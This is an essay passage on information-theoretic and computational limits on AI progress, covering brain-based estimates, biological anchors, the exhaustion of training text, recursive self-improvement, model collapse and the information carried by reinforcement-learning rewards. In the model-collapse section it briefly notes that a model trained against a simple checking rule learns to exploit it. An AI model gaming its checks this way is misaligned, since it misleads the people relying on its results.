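Thomas Landauer's *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) estimated the information in an adult's long-term memory. Landauer was a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, not the Rolf Landauer of the heat limit. Ralph Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988) describes the method. Landauer gathered experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words or short passages of music. Minutes to days later, they took true/false or multiple-choice tests, which can detect even a vague memory. People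 who had never seen the material also took the tests, to measure how much could be guessed. If this second group gets a true/false question right half the time and the first group always gets it right, the question has detected one bit of memory. Dividing the total number of bits by the time spent studying gave very nearly 2 bits per second, whatever the kind of material.

Two bits a second for 16 waking hours a day over 70 years comes to about 3 × 10⁹ bits. Landauer also accounted for forgetting, and his various estimates were around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. They leave out skills such as riding a bicycle, and Landauer titled a follow-up *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). In the original paper, he speculated that people retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has far more hardware than it needs to store them.

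The hardware estimate requires a figure for one synapse. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) derives one from electron microscope images of the rat hippocampus, a region important for forming memories. Most synapses there sit on small bulges called spines, and a larger spine means a stronger synapse. Sometimes one neuron's output fibre makes two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses have received the same signals on the same branch, so experience should have made them equally strong. Any difference in spine size therefore shows how imprecisely the brain sets synaptic strength.

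Bartol and colleagues compared 17 such pairs from three rats. Within a pair, the standard deviation of the two volumes was typically 8.3% of their mean. Across all spines, the largest was about 60 times the smallest. They then asked how many sizes could fit into that range if an ideal observer had to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. This requires each size to be about 17% larger than the one below it, so the number of sizes is

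ln 60 / ln 1.17 ≈ 26

and log₂ 26 is 4.7 bits. They regard this as a minimum, since errors in measuring the spines would make the pairs look less alike than they are. But 26 sizes amount to 4.7 bits only if all of them are equally common, which they are not. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, which estimates the information differently, gives 2.7 to 2.8 bits for spine volume in the same region and between 1.9 and 3.4 across mammalian brains.

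Synapses also need time to reach this precision, because they often fail to pass a spike on. Bartol and colleagues calculate that a synapse that succeeds one time in ten has to average over about 1,300 spikes to set its size this precisely, which takes 22 minutes at one spike per second.

Zheng and Meister multiply 10¹⁴ synapses by 5 bits each to get 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 50 terabytes. They call this a vast overestimate of what the brain stores, because it assumes that every combination of synaptic strengths would make a viable brain. They instead estimate how much information a person could take in over a lifetime. Someone who absorbed 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would take in 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, which is less than 4 gigabytes.

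This calculation would fail if people learn a great deal without noticing. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges spread over about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their visual cortex partly rewired to match. Even if it had adapted perfectly, it would have learned only log₂ (180/40), or about 2 bits. But this covers only one very simple statistic, and nobody seems to have directly measured what a child picks up by watching things fall over or listening to adults talk. Medical Xpress' *Researchers estimate it takes approximately 1.5 megabytes of data to store language* (2019) reports that Francis Mollica and colleagues put the total for language at 1.56 megabytes, of which the rules of syntax take only 700 bits. Learning all of it over 18 years would mean learning about 1,900 bits a day.

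### The genome as a cap on innate design

Whatever a brain does not learn must come from inherited instructions. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ bases. Each base is one of four letters and can hold at most 2 bits, so the genome can hold at most about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or roughly 800 megabytes. Zheng and Meister treat this as a generous upper limit, because only a small fraction of the bases encode genes and not all of those genes are active in the brain.

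The genome has 0.00006 bits for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, so it cannot list their strengths one by one and must contain rules that apply to many cells at once. The retina, for example, has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and each type follows the same wiring rules wherever it occurs. People who expect rapid progress in AI find this encouraging because the starting design that turns experience into an adult mind fits into 800 megabytes, while the file for the 8-billion-parameter model is 32 gigabytes.

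The cap limits only the length of the design. A short program can still be hard to find and slow to run, and natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to find this one. The 800 megabytes also exclude the living cell that reads the genome and the mother's body in which the brain first develops, and a genome can't produce a brain without both.

The following table puts the figures in the same unit, using a lifetime of 100 years for the two that are rates.

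| What is counted | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signals reaching the senses, at 10⁹ bits per second | 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Strengths of all synapses, at 5 bits each | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Perception or action, at 10 bits per second | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| The genome | 6 × 10⁹ |
| Learned material that memory tests detect | 10⁹ |
| One language | 1.2 × 10⁷ |

All six figures could be right at once, but estimates of how much memory an artificial mind needs differ greatly depending on whether they use the second row or the fifth. Merkle used the fifth and concluded in 1988 that little more hardware than already existed could support human skills, "if only we knew the correct way to organize that hardware".

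### From a brain estimate to a date

In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers combined an unusually high estimate of the brain's computing power with the growth rate of supercomputers. He was responding to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI around 2030. Dettmers thought Kurzweil's model of the neuron was out of date. Neurons produce electrical pulses called dendritic spikes within their branches, so a single cell can process its inputs in stages before it fires. Dettmers therefore modelled each neuron as a small convolutional network, a neural network that applies the same small filter repeatedly across its input.

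Most of the total came from the cerebellum, whose tiny granule cells make up about 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Dettmers gave each granule cell a filter of 3 branches by 4 dendrites by 5 time steps. He gave the cerebellum's 100 million Purkinje cells, which have about 100,000 synapses each, filters of 10 by 1,000 by 5. His total for the brain was 1.075 × 10²¹ operations per second, which he considered a lower bound because it left out the work of proteins and genes inside the cell.

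The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 5.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on a benchmark meant to resemble practical work. The estimate for the brain was 1.9 million times higher, a gap of 21 doublings. Machines would close it in 2053 if their speed doubled every 1.8 years, or in 2078 if it doubled every three years, the rate at which connections between computers were improving. Dettmers thought a date after 2100 might be close to right, because the brain figure was a lower bound and training neural networks strains those connections more than the benchmark does. He concluded that a technological singularity, in which AI rapidly surpasses human intelligence, was unlikely this century.

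The hardware half of this argument depends on the benchmark. About a million H100s would reach 10²¹ operations per second at full speed, although the operations are less precise and the memory and connections between chips would slow them down. The other half, that a machine must perform as many operations as the brain does, is much harder to establish than the claim that this many would be enough. Dettmers replied that evolution had optimised the brain ruthlessly, because an organ that uses so many calories must provide enough benefit to justify them, and that it was naive to expect to do better with less while nobody understood how the brain learns. This is a fair warning against overconfidence, but evolution selected for animals that could survive on the food available, using living cells, and not for brains that minimised floating-point operations. The chess computers in Moravec's example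 managed with a thirtieth of the computing power he estimated for the brain, and his estimate is ten million times lower than Dettmers's.

### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used estimates of the brain's computing speed to forecast the compute needed to train a transformative model, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so the figure for the brain's speed has to be multiplied by a length of time spent learning. Biology offers several candidates for that length, which Cotra turned into six hypotheses, or anchors.

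| Anchor | What sets the training compute | Median, with 2020 methods (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ |
| Genome | A model that computes as much as a brain but has only about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after hours or days | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
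| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | The computation of all animals since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. It starts from the computation a brain performs in 32 years, the period given in the research organisation Epoch AI's account of the method. That is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second the brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, largely because the things people build have usually been much less efficient than their counterparts in nature. The result still seemed low to Cotra, who gave this anchor a weight of only 5%.

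The neural network anchors, which Cotra weighted most heavily, assume a model that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, the time it takes to do what a person does in one second. That is ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain, to allow for the cruder designs of 2020. The number of parameters is derived from this figure. In existing networks, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 operations per pass through the network, and Cotra expected 0.1 to 10 passes a second to be enough, judging by how fast people speak, read and react. These ranges imply 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters, with a central value of 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses that Cotra assumed for the brain.

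How much data such a model needs depends on its parameters and on the effective horizon, the length of time it has to run before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. In simplified form,

training compute = F × H × N

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, H the horizon in subjective seconds, and N the number of horizons' worth of data. N comes from a scaling law and grows as a power of the number of parameters. With a horizon of one second, the short-horizon median of 10³¹ corresponds to an N of 10¹⁵, or about three horizons per parameter:

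10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹⁵ = 10³¹

If the horizon is a year instead (3 × 10⁷ seconds), the same calculation gives 3 × 10³⁸, close to the long-horizon median. Cotra called the horizon the biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. A customer-service model might learn nearly everything from predicting the next word, while skills that evolved through selection over whole generations might need feedback over years.

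The short-horizon anchor's estimate of 10³¹ operations exceeds the lifetime anchor's 10²⁴ mainly because it assumes much more training experience. Its 10¹⁵ seconds equal 32 million years, a million times what a person has had by age 32. The model also performs ten times as many operations per second as the brain, which accounts for the rest of the gap. The anchor's processing speed is therefore based on biology, and its data requirement on the neural networks of 2020. As Ahuja and Schmidt point out in their review of the evolution anchor, Cotra's framework estimates the compute needed with 2020 architectures and algorithms. Cotra then assumed that better methods would halve the short-horizon anchor's requirement every three years until it had fallen about a hundredfold.

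The evolution anchor avoids the question of how efficiently machines learn by counting all the computation in animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history. Spread over a billion years, the total of 10⁴¹ FLOP averages 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, equivalent to 3 billion human brains at 10¹⁵ each. The argument is that if blind variation and selection could produce general intelligence with that much computation, engineers should not need more. But the total leaves out the animals' environment, which a computer rerunning evolution would also have to simulate. Evolution may also have been lucky, since we could only find ourselves on a planet where it had produced intelligence.

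### What the view can support

The anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, which makes them a poor way to pick a year. *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the specific criticisms of Cotra's method but argues that it is still useful for setting bounds on when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra assigned a 10% probability to all six anchors being far too low.

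The view is strongest as a conditional claim about how much computation is enough. About 10¹⁵ FLOP per second should be enough to run a program as good as the brain's, and 10²¹ almost certainly would be. About 10²⁴ FLOP should be enough to train it if the learning method and starting design are as good as those evolution produced. These conditions matter a great deal. The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, nearly as much as the lifetime estimate, yet a model of that kind falls well short of an educated adult. By this reckoning, the shortfall is due far more to the learning method than to a lack of computation.

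A machine could reach the same results as the brain in another way, so the brain does not show the minimum computation needed. This is also the core of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to Cotra's anchors. The brain does not set a maximum either. A human skull has to fit through a birth canal, and a person has to find enough food to supply the brain's 20 watts, while a data centre can draw millions of times as much power. Deriving an upper limit on machines from the brain requires a further premise, such as the researcher Jacob Cannell's claim that the brain already computes about as efficiently as physics allows.

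## The view that a learner cannot exceed the information in its data

Estimates based on the brain count the operations a learner performs, but a learner also needs data. People who take this view argue that a language model cannot know more about the world than its training text contains, so progress must stall once developers have used up what humans have written. Some of them extend the argument to programs that rewrite themselves and to models that learn by trial and error.

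The case starts from the data processing inequality. Let W be whatever there is to learn about the world, D the training data and M the trained model. Training depends on the world only through the data, so

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D)

The computer scientist Hector Zenil uses the inequality in this way in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (2026). Random choices during training add no information about W, because they are unrelated to it. Text that the model writes adds none either, so a successor trained on D and the first model's output still has at most I(W; D) of information about W. For example, training on text from before an election can't reveal more about who will win than that text already indicated.

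The theorem is undisputed, but the prediction that AI progress will stall also depends on two further premises. One is that human text supplies nearly all the information that matters, so developers cannot replace it when it runs out. The other is that a model improves only by gaining information about the world.

### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public human text for Epoch AI. Google's index has about 250 billion web pages. An average page contains 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

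250 × 10⁹ × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁴ tokens

When Villalobos and colleagues let each figure vary over its plausible range, the central estimate rose to 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then lowered the estimate because only 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, is good enough to train on. They also raised it because developers can train on the same text several times, which they count as equivalent to having up to five times as much fresh text. These adjustments partly cancel out, leaving about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

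The largest training sets of 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate they would grow thirtyfold in 3.9 years and exhaust the stock of text in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues give an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. The date also depends on how developers divide their computing power between model size and amount of text. Many train a small model on more text than is optimal for their training budget, because a small model is cheaper to run. If they use five times the optimal amount, the stock runs out in 2027. If they use the optimal amount, about 20 tokens per parameter, there is enough text for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 70,000 times the compute of the earlier 8-billion-parameter example.

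An earlier forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than books and scientific papers do, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. They also found that repeating text works well, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The estimate grew mainly because developers had learned to use more of the existing text, not because people had written much more in the two years between forecasts. Estimates of the stock of data therefore depend partly on what present methods can do.

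Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030* (2025), forecasts that general-purpose public text could plausibly run out before 2027, but that training data as a whole probably will not run out by 2030. Developers can add images, video and synthetic data, which models generate. Villalobos and colleagues, who made the best-known estimate of the shortage, put the images on the web at the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens of text and the video at 1,350 trillion. They also calculate that enlarging the model while keeping the text fixed could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off. They think progress beyond 2030 will need new techniques, but they expect developers to find them and so do not predict a stall.

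Villalobos and colleagues estimate that internet users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, though search engines can't reach much of this text. Machines write a growing share of new pages. Kumari, in *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?* (2026), reports a Pew Research Center analysis of nearly 490,000 web pages. In the sample from July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did more than a third of those published since the release of ChatGPT. By the data processing inequality, a page that a model wrote from its training text alone adds no information about W, but a person who tests a product or interviews someone can still add some, even if a model helps write the page.

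### How much a model keeps

A model's capacity also limits how much it can learn. The earlier example model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At roughly 3 bits per token, that text contains 4.5 × 10¹³ bits, about 1,500 times as much as the model can memorise at the rate Morris and colleagues measured. With the lower capacity in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, the ratio would be about 7,000.

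Such a model cannot store its training text, so it has to find patterns that many texts share. Morris and colleagues measured this by splitting the information a model holds about a text into general patterns and memorisation of that text. They first calculated the length of a code for the text using a reference model that already captured the general patterns of the language. If the trained model made the code shorter still, they counted the difference as memorisation. When they trained models on real text, memorisation rose with the size of the dataset until the model reached its capacity. With still more data, the models memorised less of each passage and got better at predicting text they had never seen.

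Developers can increase a model's capacity by adding parameters, but the comparison shows how little of the text's information ends up in the model. Much of the lost information is accidental, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose, but some of it is presumably useful. Nobody seems to have measured how much is of each kind, so I(W; D), the quantity that is supposed to stop progress, has no known value. Even if we can work out from the token count when developers will have used all the text, we don't know when models will have learned everything in it.

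### Programs that rewrite themselves

The data-compression researcher Matt Mahoney applied a similar argument to recursive self-improvement, in which a program writes a better version of itself and each new version does the same. *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), his message to a mailing list about advanced AI, lists objections to recursive self-improvement, including that a program cannot output a program of greater algorithmic complexity (another name for Kolmogorov complexity). Peter de Blanc replied with a counterexample, quoted in McCabe (2008). A program could output a copy of itself with a model number in its memory, and each copy could do the same with the number raised by one. The program would then have infinitely many different descendants. Only finitely many programs have descriptions as short as the original's, so some of the descendants must be more complex.

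The gain is tiny, however, and Mahoney went on to prove how tiny. Yampolskiy (2015), in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, sets out the definitions. A goal is a function that gives every output a score. A self-improving program starts a sequence P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, in which each program outputs the next, with no input from outside, and each does better on the goal than the one before. To describe the nth program, it is enough to give the first one and the number n, along with the instruction to run each program and take its output until the nth appears. Therefore

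K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + c

where c is a constant. K(n) is about log₂ n, plus smaller terms. A million generations of rewriting add some 20 bits to the algorithmic complexity of the original, and a billion generations add 30. De Blanc's counter shows where these bits come from, since they do nothing more than record how many generations have passed.

The proof covers every possible program that receives no outside input. A program that reads one web page per generation can gain far more than 20 bits, and so can one that runs experiments. A program that flips coins can also gain complexity, though the extra bits would be noise.

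Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, surveys other obstacles to self-improvement. A program that rewrites itself has to judge whether the result is an improvement. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a property such as being very intelligent. Yampolskiy accepts that this need not matter for programs designed for a purpose, but thinks testing them would still be hard. A new version might be better at chess and worse at poker, and nobody has a good test for intelligence far above the human level. Small bugs could also build up over generations, as mutations do, until the program fails. These are reasons to expect difficulty, but unlike Mahoney's inequality, they do not put a number on how much a program could improve.

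### Models that learn from their own output

Zenil's paper brings the argument to today's models. It describes a loop in which each model learns from a mixture of fresh human data and its predecessor's output:

P′ₜ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

Here P is the true distribution of human data, Qₜ is the distribution the model has learned by round t, and αₜ is the share of fresh data in that round. Zenil argues that a system improving without human help would eventually have to rely on its own output, so αₜ would approach zero. He proves that the model's output then becomes less varied and the distribution it has learned drifts.

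Suppose a model has learned that a coin lands heads half the time. It generates 100 tosses, of which 53 happen to be heads, and its successor learns a probability of 53%. If each new model learns only from 100 tosses generated by the one before, the probability p drifts at random, with no tendency to return to 50%. The product p(1 − p), which measures how varied the tosses are, shrinks by 1% per round on average, so after 100 rounds its average is 37% of the original value. Eventually a model always predicts heads or always predicts tails, and every later model does the same.

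The result depends on several assumptions. Zenil shows that if the share of fresh data stays constant and the model can represent any distribution exactly, the loop converges to the true distribution. Sample size also matters. If the coin model started with 100 tosses and doubled the number every round, about 98% of the variety would survive on average, however many rounds followed. The result also assumes that the loop discards the human data from earlier rounds, which developers have no reason to do, and that each model imitates whatever its predecessor produced, regardless of quality.

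Whatever selects the good output can add information. Zenil discusses AlphaZero, a program that became extremely strong at chess and Go by playing against itself, with the rules of the game determining the winner. He accepts that a perfect check of this kind allows improvement without human data, but argues that open-ended reasoning and the physical world have no such check. Another model used as the checker can degrade in the same way, and if the checker is a simple rule, the model being trained learns to exploit it. Zenil therefore limits the impossibility claim to systems whose ground truth is not encoded in a "formal, executable environment". This large exception includes mathematics with proof-checking software and much of programming.

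Zenil's remedy is to add methods that search for short programs that could have generated the data. He presents these as an escape from the data processing inequality, but the inequality covers every kind of processing, including a search for programs. Such a search cannot add Shannon information about the source of the data, though it may well be useful.

### At most one bit per attempt

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. Developers use this to train language models on problems with checkable answers, and the reward is often just pass or fail. If the model passes with probability p, the reward can carry at most its own entropy:

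h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is 1 bit. At p = 0.01 it is 0.081 bits, the same as for the coin that lands heads 99 times in 100. A success gives 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure gives only 0.014 bits.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares this with ordinary training on text. A token is one of 50,000 to 100,000 possibilities, so it supplies at most about 16 bits, or about 11 once the model has learned how common each token is. The figure of 3 bits used earlier is more accurate for a well-trained model. At 3 bits, one token supplies as much information as 3 attempts with a 50% success rate, or 37 attempts with a 1% success rate.

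An attempt is also far longer than a token. The last column of the table assumes the model writes 10,000 tokens before it gets its reward.

| Success rate | Most bits per attempt | Most bits per token written |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 0.47 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 0.081 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

At a success rate of 50%, the model has to write at least 30,000 tokens to receive as much information as it would get from reading one. At a success rate of 1%, the minimum is about 370,000. Poorly chosen tasks raise the number further. For example, a model that always solves half its tasks and never solves the other half has an average success rate of 50%, but once it is clear which tasks it solves, its rewards carry no information.

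An experiment supports the calculation. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues, studied adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, even very small adapters did as well as training the whole model. Schulman and colleagues had expected this because the rewards supply so few bits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of 2 bits per parameter for adapters on one model with 1.5 billion parameters, though the true figure may be higher. At 2 bits per parameter, the information from a million pass-or-fail rewards would fill at most half the capacity of an adapter with a million parameters.

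The same experiment weakens the argument that reinforcement learning cannot achieve much. If small adapters are enough, a few bits can greatly change a model's performance. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats it as a puzzle that the method works even though attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. It works partly because the model already has some chance of success. If 1% of its answers to a question are right, picking out that 1% takes only log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. When the chance is close to zero, the model almost never produces a success to learn from, so the limit is most serious for tasks far beyond the model's current ability.

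The limit of h(p) also assumes that the model receives only the reward from outside. A model that searches the web or runs a program during its attempt receives the results too, and a written correction can carry many more bits than a pass or a fail.

### Information counted as if computation were free

Yampolskiy's survey includes a short attempt to prove that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program that cannot solve a certain problem could rewrite itself into one that can. It could then solve the problem by rewriting itself and running the result, which contradicts the assumption that it cannot. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* answers a similar argument by pointing out that even if a machine can simulate anything it could build, the new machine can run much faster than the simulation.

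All the arguments in this section measure information without regard to how much computation is used, a premise that Yampolskiy's proof makes clear. Neither Shannon's measures nor Kolmogorov's include computing time, so the entropy of a reward, for instance, is the same whether the test that determines it took a second or a year.

The rules of checkers, for example, fit on a page and determine the best move in every position. A complete table of those moves therefore has hardly more algorithmic complexity than the rules. A player with unlimited time to think would learn nothing from the table, but one with a minute per move would learn a great deal. How soon a shortage of data limits AI depends partly on how much of what models lack is already implied by the data but takes too much computation to work out when it is needed.

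## The view that better methods move the bounds

The computation needed to solve a problem depends on the method, and people keep finding better methods. Those who take this view accept that chips, text and energy are finite, but point out that estimates of the maximum capability these resources allow are based on how much existing methods get out of them.

The most capability that anyone could get from an amount R of some resource is

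C(R) = the maximum, over all methods m, of Cₘ(R)

Measuring an existing method gives one value of Cₘ(R), which is a lower bound on the maximum, C(R). The maximum could be much larger. An upper bound requires a proof that no method can exceed it, including methods nobody has thought of. Several of the limits described so far combine such a proof for one part of the argument with an estimate for the rest.

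| Limit | What holds for every method | What a new method can change |
|---|---|---|
| Heat of computation | At least kT ln 2 per erased bit | Bits erased per operation, operations per useful result |
| Stock of human text | A model trained only on the text learns no more about the world than the text contains | How much the model learns per token, and what other data it can use |
| Pass-or-fail rewards | At most 1 bit per reward | Success rate, length of attempts, other feedback |
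| Compute to train a brain-sized network | Nothing | The whole figure |

### Multiplying in fewer steps

Experience with existing methods can badly mislead people about what is possible, as it did with multiplication. The method taught in school multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two n-digit numbers require n² small multiplications. In 1960 Kolmogorov, who later proposed measuring information by program length, conjectured at a Moscow State University seminar that every method needed about n² steps. He reasoned that people had been multiplying for thousands of years and would have found a faster method if one existed. Within a week, Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a faster method.

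To multiply 23 by 41, write the numbers as 10a + b and 10c + d, so that a = 2, b = 3, c = 4 and d = 1. Then

(10a + b)(10c + d) = 100ac + 10(ad + bc) + bd

which seems to need four multiplications: ac, ad, bc and bd. Karatsuba noticed that the middle term needs only the sum of ad and bc, and that

ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd

Since ac and bd are needed anyway, finding the middle term takes only one more multiplication. Here ac = 8, bd = 3 and (2 + 3)(4 + 1) = 25. The middle term is 25 − 8 − 3 = 14, and the answer is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943.

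Saving one multiplication out of four hardly matters for two-digit numbers, but a and b can also be the two halves of a longer number. The same trick then works on each of the three smaller products, and on the products inside those. After k halvings there are 3ᵏ one-digit multiplications instead of 4ᵏ. For a number of n = 2ᵏ digits, 3ᵏ equals n raised to the power log₂ 3, or about n¹·⁵⁸⁵.

| Digits in each number | School method | Karatsuba's method | Ratio |
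|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 59,049 | 18 |
| 1,048,576 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 315 |

The table leaves out the extra additions and subtractions in Karatsuba's method, which make the school method faster for short numbers. The number of these operations grows no faster than n¹·⁵⁸⁵, so Karatsuba's advantage still increases with length. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method whose number of steps grows only as n log n.

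Some limit remains, because any method of multiplying two n-digit numbers provably has to read all 2n digits. Kolmogorov's conjectured limit of n² rested on the failure of past generations to find a faster method, but hardly anyone before computers had a reason to look for one that is faster only for very long numbers.

### Why a count for the brain may not carry over

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) makes a similar objection to forecasts based on the brain. The essay is a dialogue with imaginary versions of earlier forecasters, including Moravec. In 1988, Moravec predicted that human-level AI would arrive around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹³ operations per second. That was his estimate of the brain's computing power at the time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

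In Yudkowsky's account, the date depends on the available computing power, on how much people know about building minds, and on how much computing power a given state of knowledge requires. Moravec had a graph for only the first of these. Let h(t) be the computing power available in year t, r(t) the least that would be enough with the methods known in that year, and r* the least that would be enough with the best possible method. Human-level AI becomes possible when

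h(t) ≥ r(t), where r(t) ≥ r*

r(t) falls as people learn more, and it rarely rises because people rarely forget a method. If Moravec's estimate for the brain was right, r* is at most 10¹³ operations per second. But he treated this figure as r(2010), and nobody in 2010 knew a method that needed so little computing power.

Yudkowsky compares this with predicting human-level AI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. Nobody would make that forecast, because brains and chips use energy so differently that we can't infer one's power needs from the other's. He argues that they use computation just as differently. A neuron seldom fires more than 200 times a second, so anything a person does in a fraction of a second can take only about 100 steps in a row, and the brain makes up for this by doing a vast number of things at once. A computer can do parallel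 steps one after another, but it usually can't do steps in parallel if each depends on the one before. He concludes that a skilled enough designer could build a mind that uses fewer operations than the brain. The argument makes this plausible but doesn't include an estimate of how many fewer.

In the essay, Yudkowsky also objects to treating better methods as a steady reduction in the computing power needed for a given result. He recalls the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The winning entry in 2007 averaged 107 separate models, because nobody then knew a standard way to turn more computing power into one much better model. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, soon provided one. Cotra assumed that progress halves the computing power needed every two or three years. At that rate, the techniques of 2006 should have matched the AI of 2021 with about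 50 times the computing power, which Yudkowsky thought plainly false.

*Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of the dispute by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes an experiment with chess programs that supports part of this objection. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had advised Cotra, compared modern programs with the computer chess champion of 1995. Modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computing power, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. By that measure, hardware mattered more. But to reach the standard of 2015, the old software would have needed so much computing power that Christiano considered it basically impossible. The amount of hardware needed to match a new idea therefore depends on the target level of performance. In the same discussion, Mark Xu suggested that each method has a range over which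 more computation helps it, and that new methods mostly extend that range.

### What aeroplanes had in common with birds

Other people who expect new methods to matter still think that biology can help predict when AI will arrive. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), supports this with the history of flight. In the late nineteenth century, sceptics could have pointed out that birds flap their wings, soar for hours and steer in ways no one could explain. Early aeroplanes did none of this well, but they did need engines that were powerful for their weight. Kokotajlo and an assistant plotted the power-to-weight ratios of historical engines and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle.

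Kokotajlo concludes that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AI will be hard to build, because evolution would have produced a complicated brain even if a simple one ten times larger worked just as well. The larger brain would need ten times the energy, and learning from ten times as much experience would mean a longer childhood, with a greater risk of being eaten by predators. Engineers don't have these constraints and can make up for missing insight with size. Similarly, with engines a hundred times more powerful, even a crude two-rotor aircraft could fly. The extra power would make a working design easier to find, but some designs, such as Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, would still fail.

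A sceptic therefore has to show that AI needs some property of the brain and that people will not find a way to provide it soon. Kokotajlo sketches such an argument about data. Running a company offers few chances to practise, so an AI that learns as slowly as present models would make expensive mistakes, and its skills would be out of date by the time it had learned them. Larger networks need less data, but perhaps still far more than people do. He calls this a good argument but does not accept it, because someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aeroplanes would need to be as energy-efficient as birds.

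Flight is weak evidence about AI, as Kokotajlo himself says. The match in flight also has a physical reason. Anything heavier than air has to support its own weight, whether it flaps or uses a propeller, so the power-to-weight ratio matters for every design. Yudkowsky disputes that operations per second play the same part in thinking.

### What an existence proof can bound

A bird proves that a machine with the power of bird muscle can fly, but it doesn't prove that nothing can fly faster or carry more. The brain gives the same kind of one-sided evidence, because a working example is one of the methods over which the maximum and the minimum run:

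least resources needed ≤ what the brain uses

best performance possible ≥ what the brain achieves

The brain therefore sets an upper limit on how much computation the problem requires, but it doesn't show how efficient a solution can be. If someone finds a way to do the brain's work with a tenth of the computation, it will still be true that the brain's amount is enough, but anyone who claimed that the brain used the least possible will be wrong.

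This limit on difficulty applies only to someone who already has a program as good as the brain's, so it doesn't limit how long finding one will take. In the discussion that Alexander collected, Vanessa Kosoy wrote that the brain gives an upper bound on the date only if people discover good algorithms soon after the hardware for them exists. If they do, AI will match biology when it has equal computing power, or earlier if biology's algorithm is a poor one. Charlie Steiner doubted that progress is so dependable. He wrote that advances in software could change the hardware requirement by more than 20 orders of magnitude and be much harder to predict than advances in hardware.

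### The anchors as an upper bound

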